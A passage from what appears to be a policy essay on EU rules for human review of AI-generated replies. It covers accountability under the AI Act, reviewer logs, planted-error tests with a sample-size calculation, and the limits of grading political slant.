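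Green's objection is strongest for correction, because nobody has shown how many well-written but false replies an approver catches. It is weaker against accountability, because the public can check whether an account names a responsible person. Article 50 is better designed than Article 14 here, because it treats review and responsibility as separate conditions. An organisation could still try to name a junior reviewer as the responsible editor, but the Commission's definition should make that difficult, since a junior reviewer rarely holds ultimate legal responsibility for what the organisation publishes.

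### What proof a rule could demand

None of these rules requires an organisation to measure what its reviewers catch. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires signatories, except media companies already bound by editorial standards, to have a review policy, identify who is responsible and describe the staff and procedures involved. It explicitly doesn't require them to document individual reviews. If someone complained about an unlabelled reply, a charity that had followed the code could therefore have no evidence that anyone had read it.

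The simplest improvement would be to keep a short record of who approved each reply, how long they spent and which source they checked. Martone and colleagues' experts already marked the passages that supported each reply, so this is practical. The record would make it easy to spot a reviewer who approves a statistic in four seconds. It wouldn't prove good judgement, and reviewers could fake the time by leaving a draft open.

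Planted errors would be better evidence. Suppose a rule required reviewers to stop more than 70% of a given kind of bad reply. To have an 80% chance of passing, a team whose true detection rate is 80% would need a test of about

*n* = [1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 152

planted replies. A team whose true rate was only 70% would pass about one time in 40. Testing insults, false facts and invented identities separately would take 456 replies, or about 15 hours of reading at two minutes each. A large operator could easily afford that. A charity that posts ten replies a day couldn't hide so many in its queue, so it would need a lighter test or one that it shared with other charities.

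The rule would also have to limit false rejections. Someone independent of the operator should write the planted replies, because an operator that writes its own test can make the errors easy to spot.

The Digital Services Act offers some precedent for demanding figures like these, since it already requires platforms to report accuracy indicators and possible error rates for automated moderation. The largest platforms must also report how many human moderators they have and their qualifications, but not how often those moderators are right.

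A regulator should test reviewers only on questions with fairly clear answers, such as whether a reply invents a speaker or misquotes a source. If a government also graded them on a disputed question, such as whether a reply leans too far left on immigration, it would be deciding which political replies people may publish without a label. A safer rule for slant would require large operators to publish their mandate, their replies and the posts that qualified for an answer, so that researchers and critics from different sides could measure the slant themselves.
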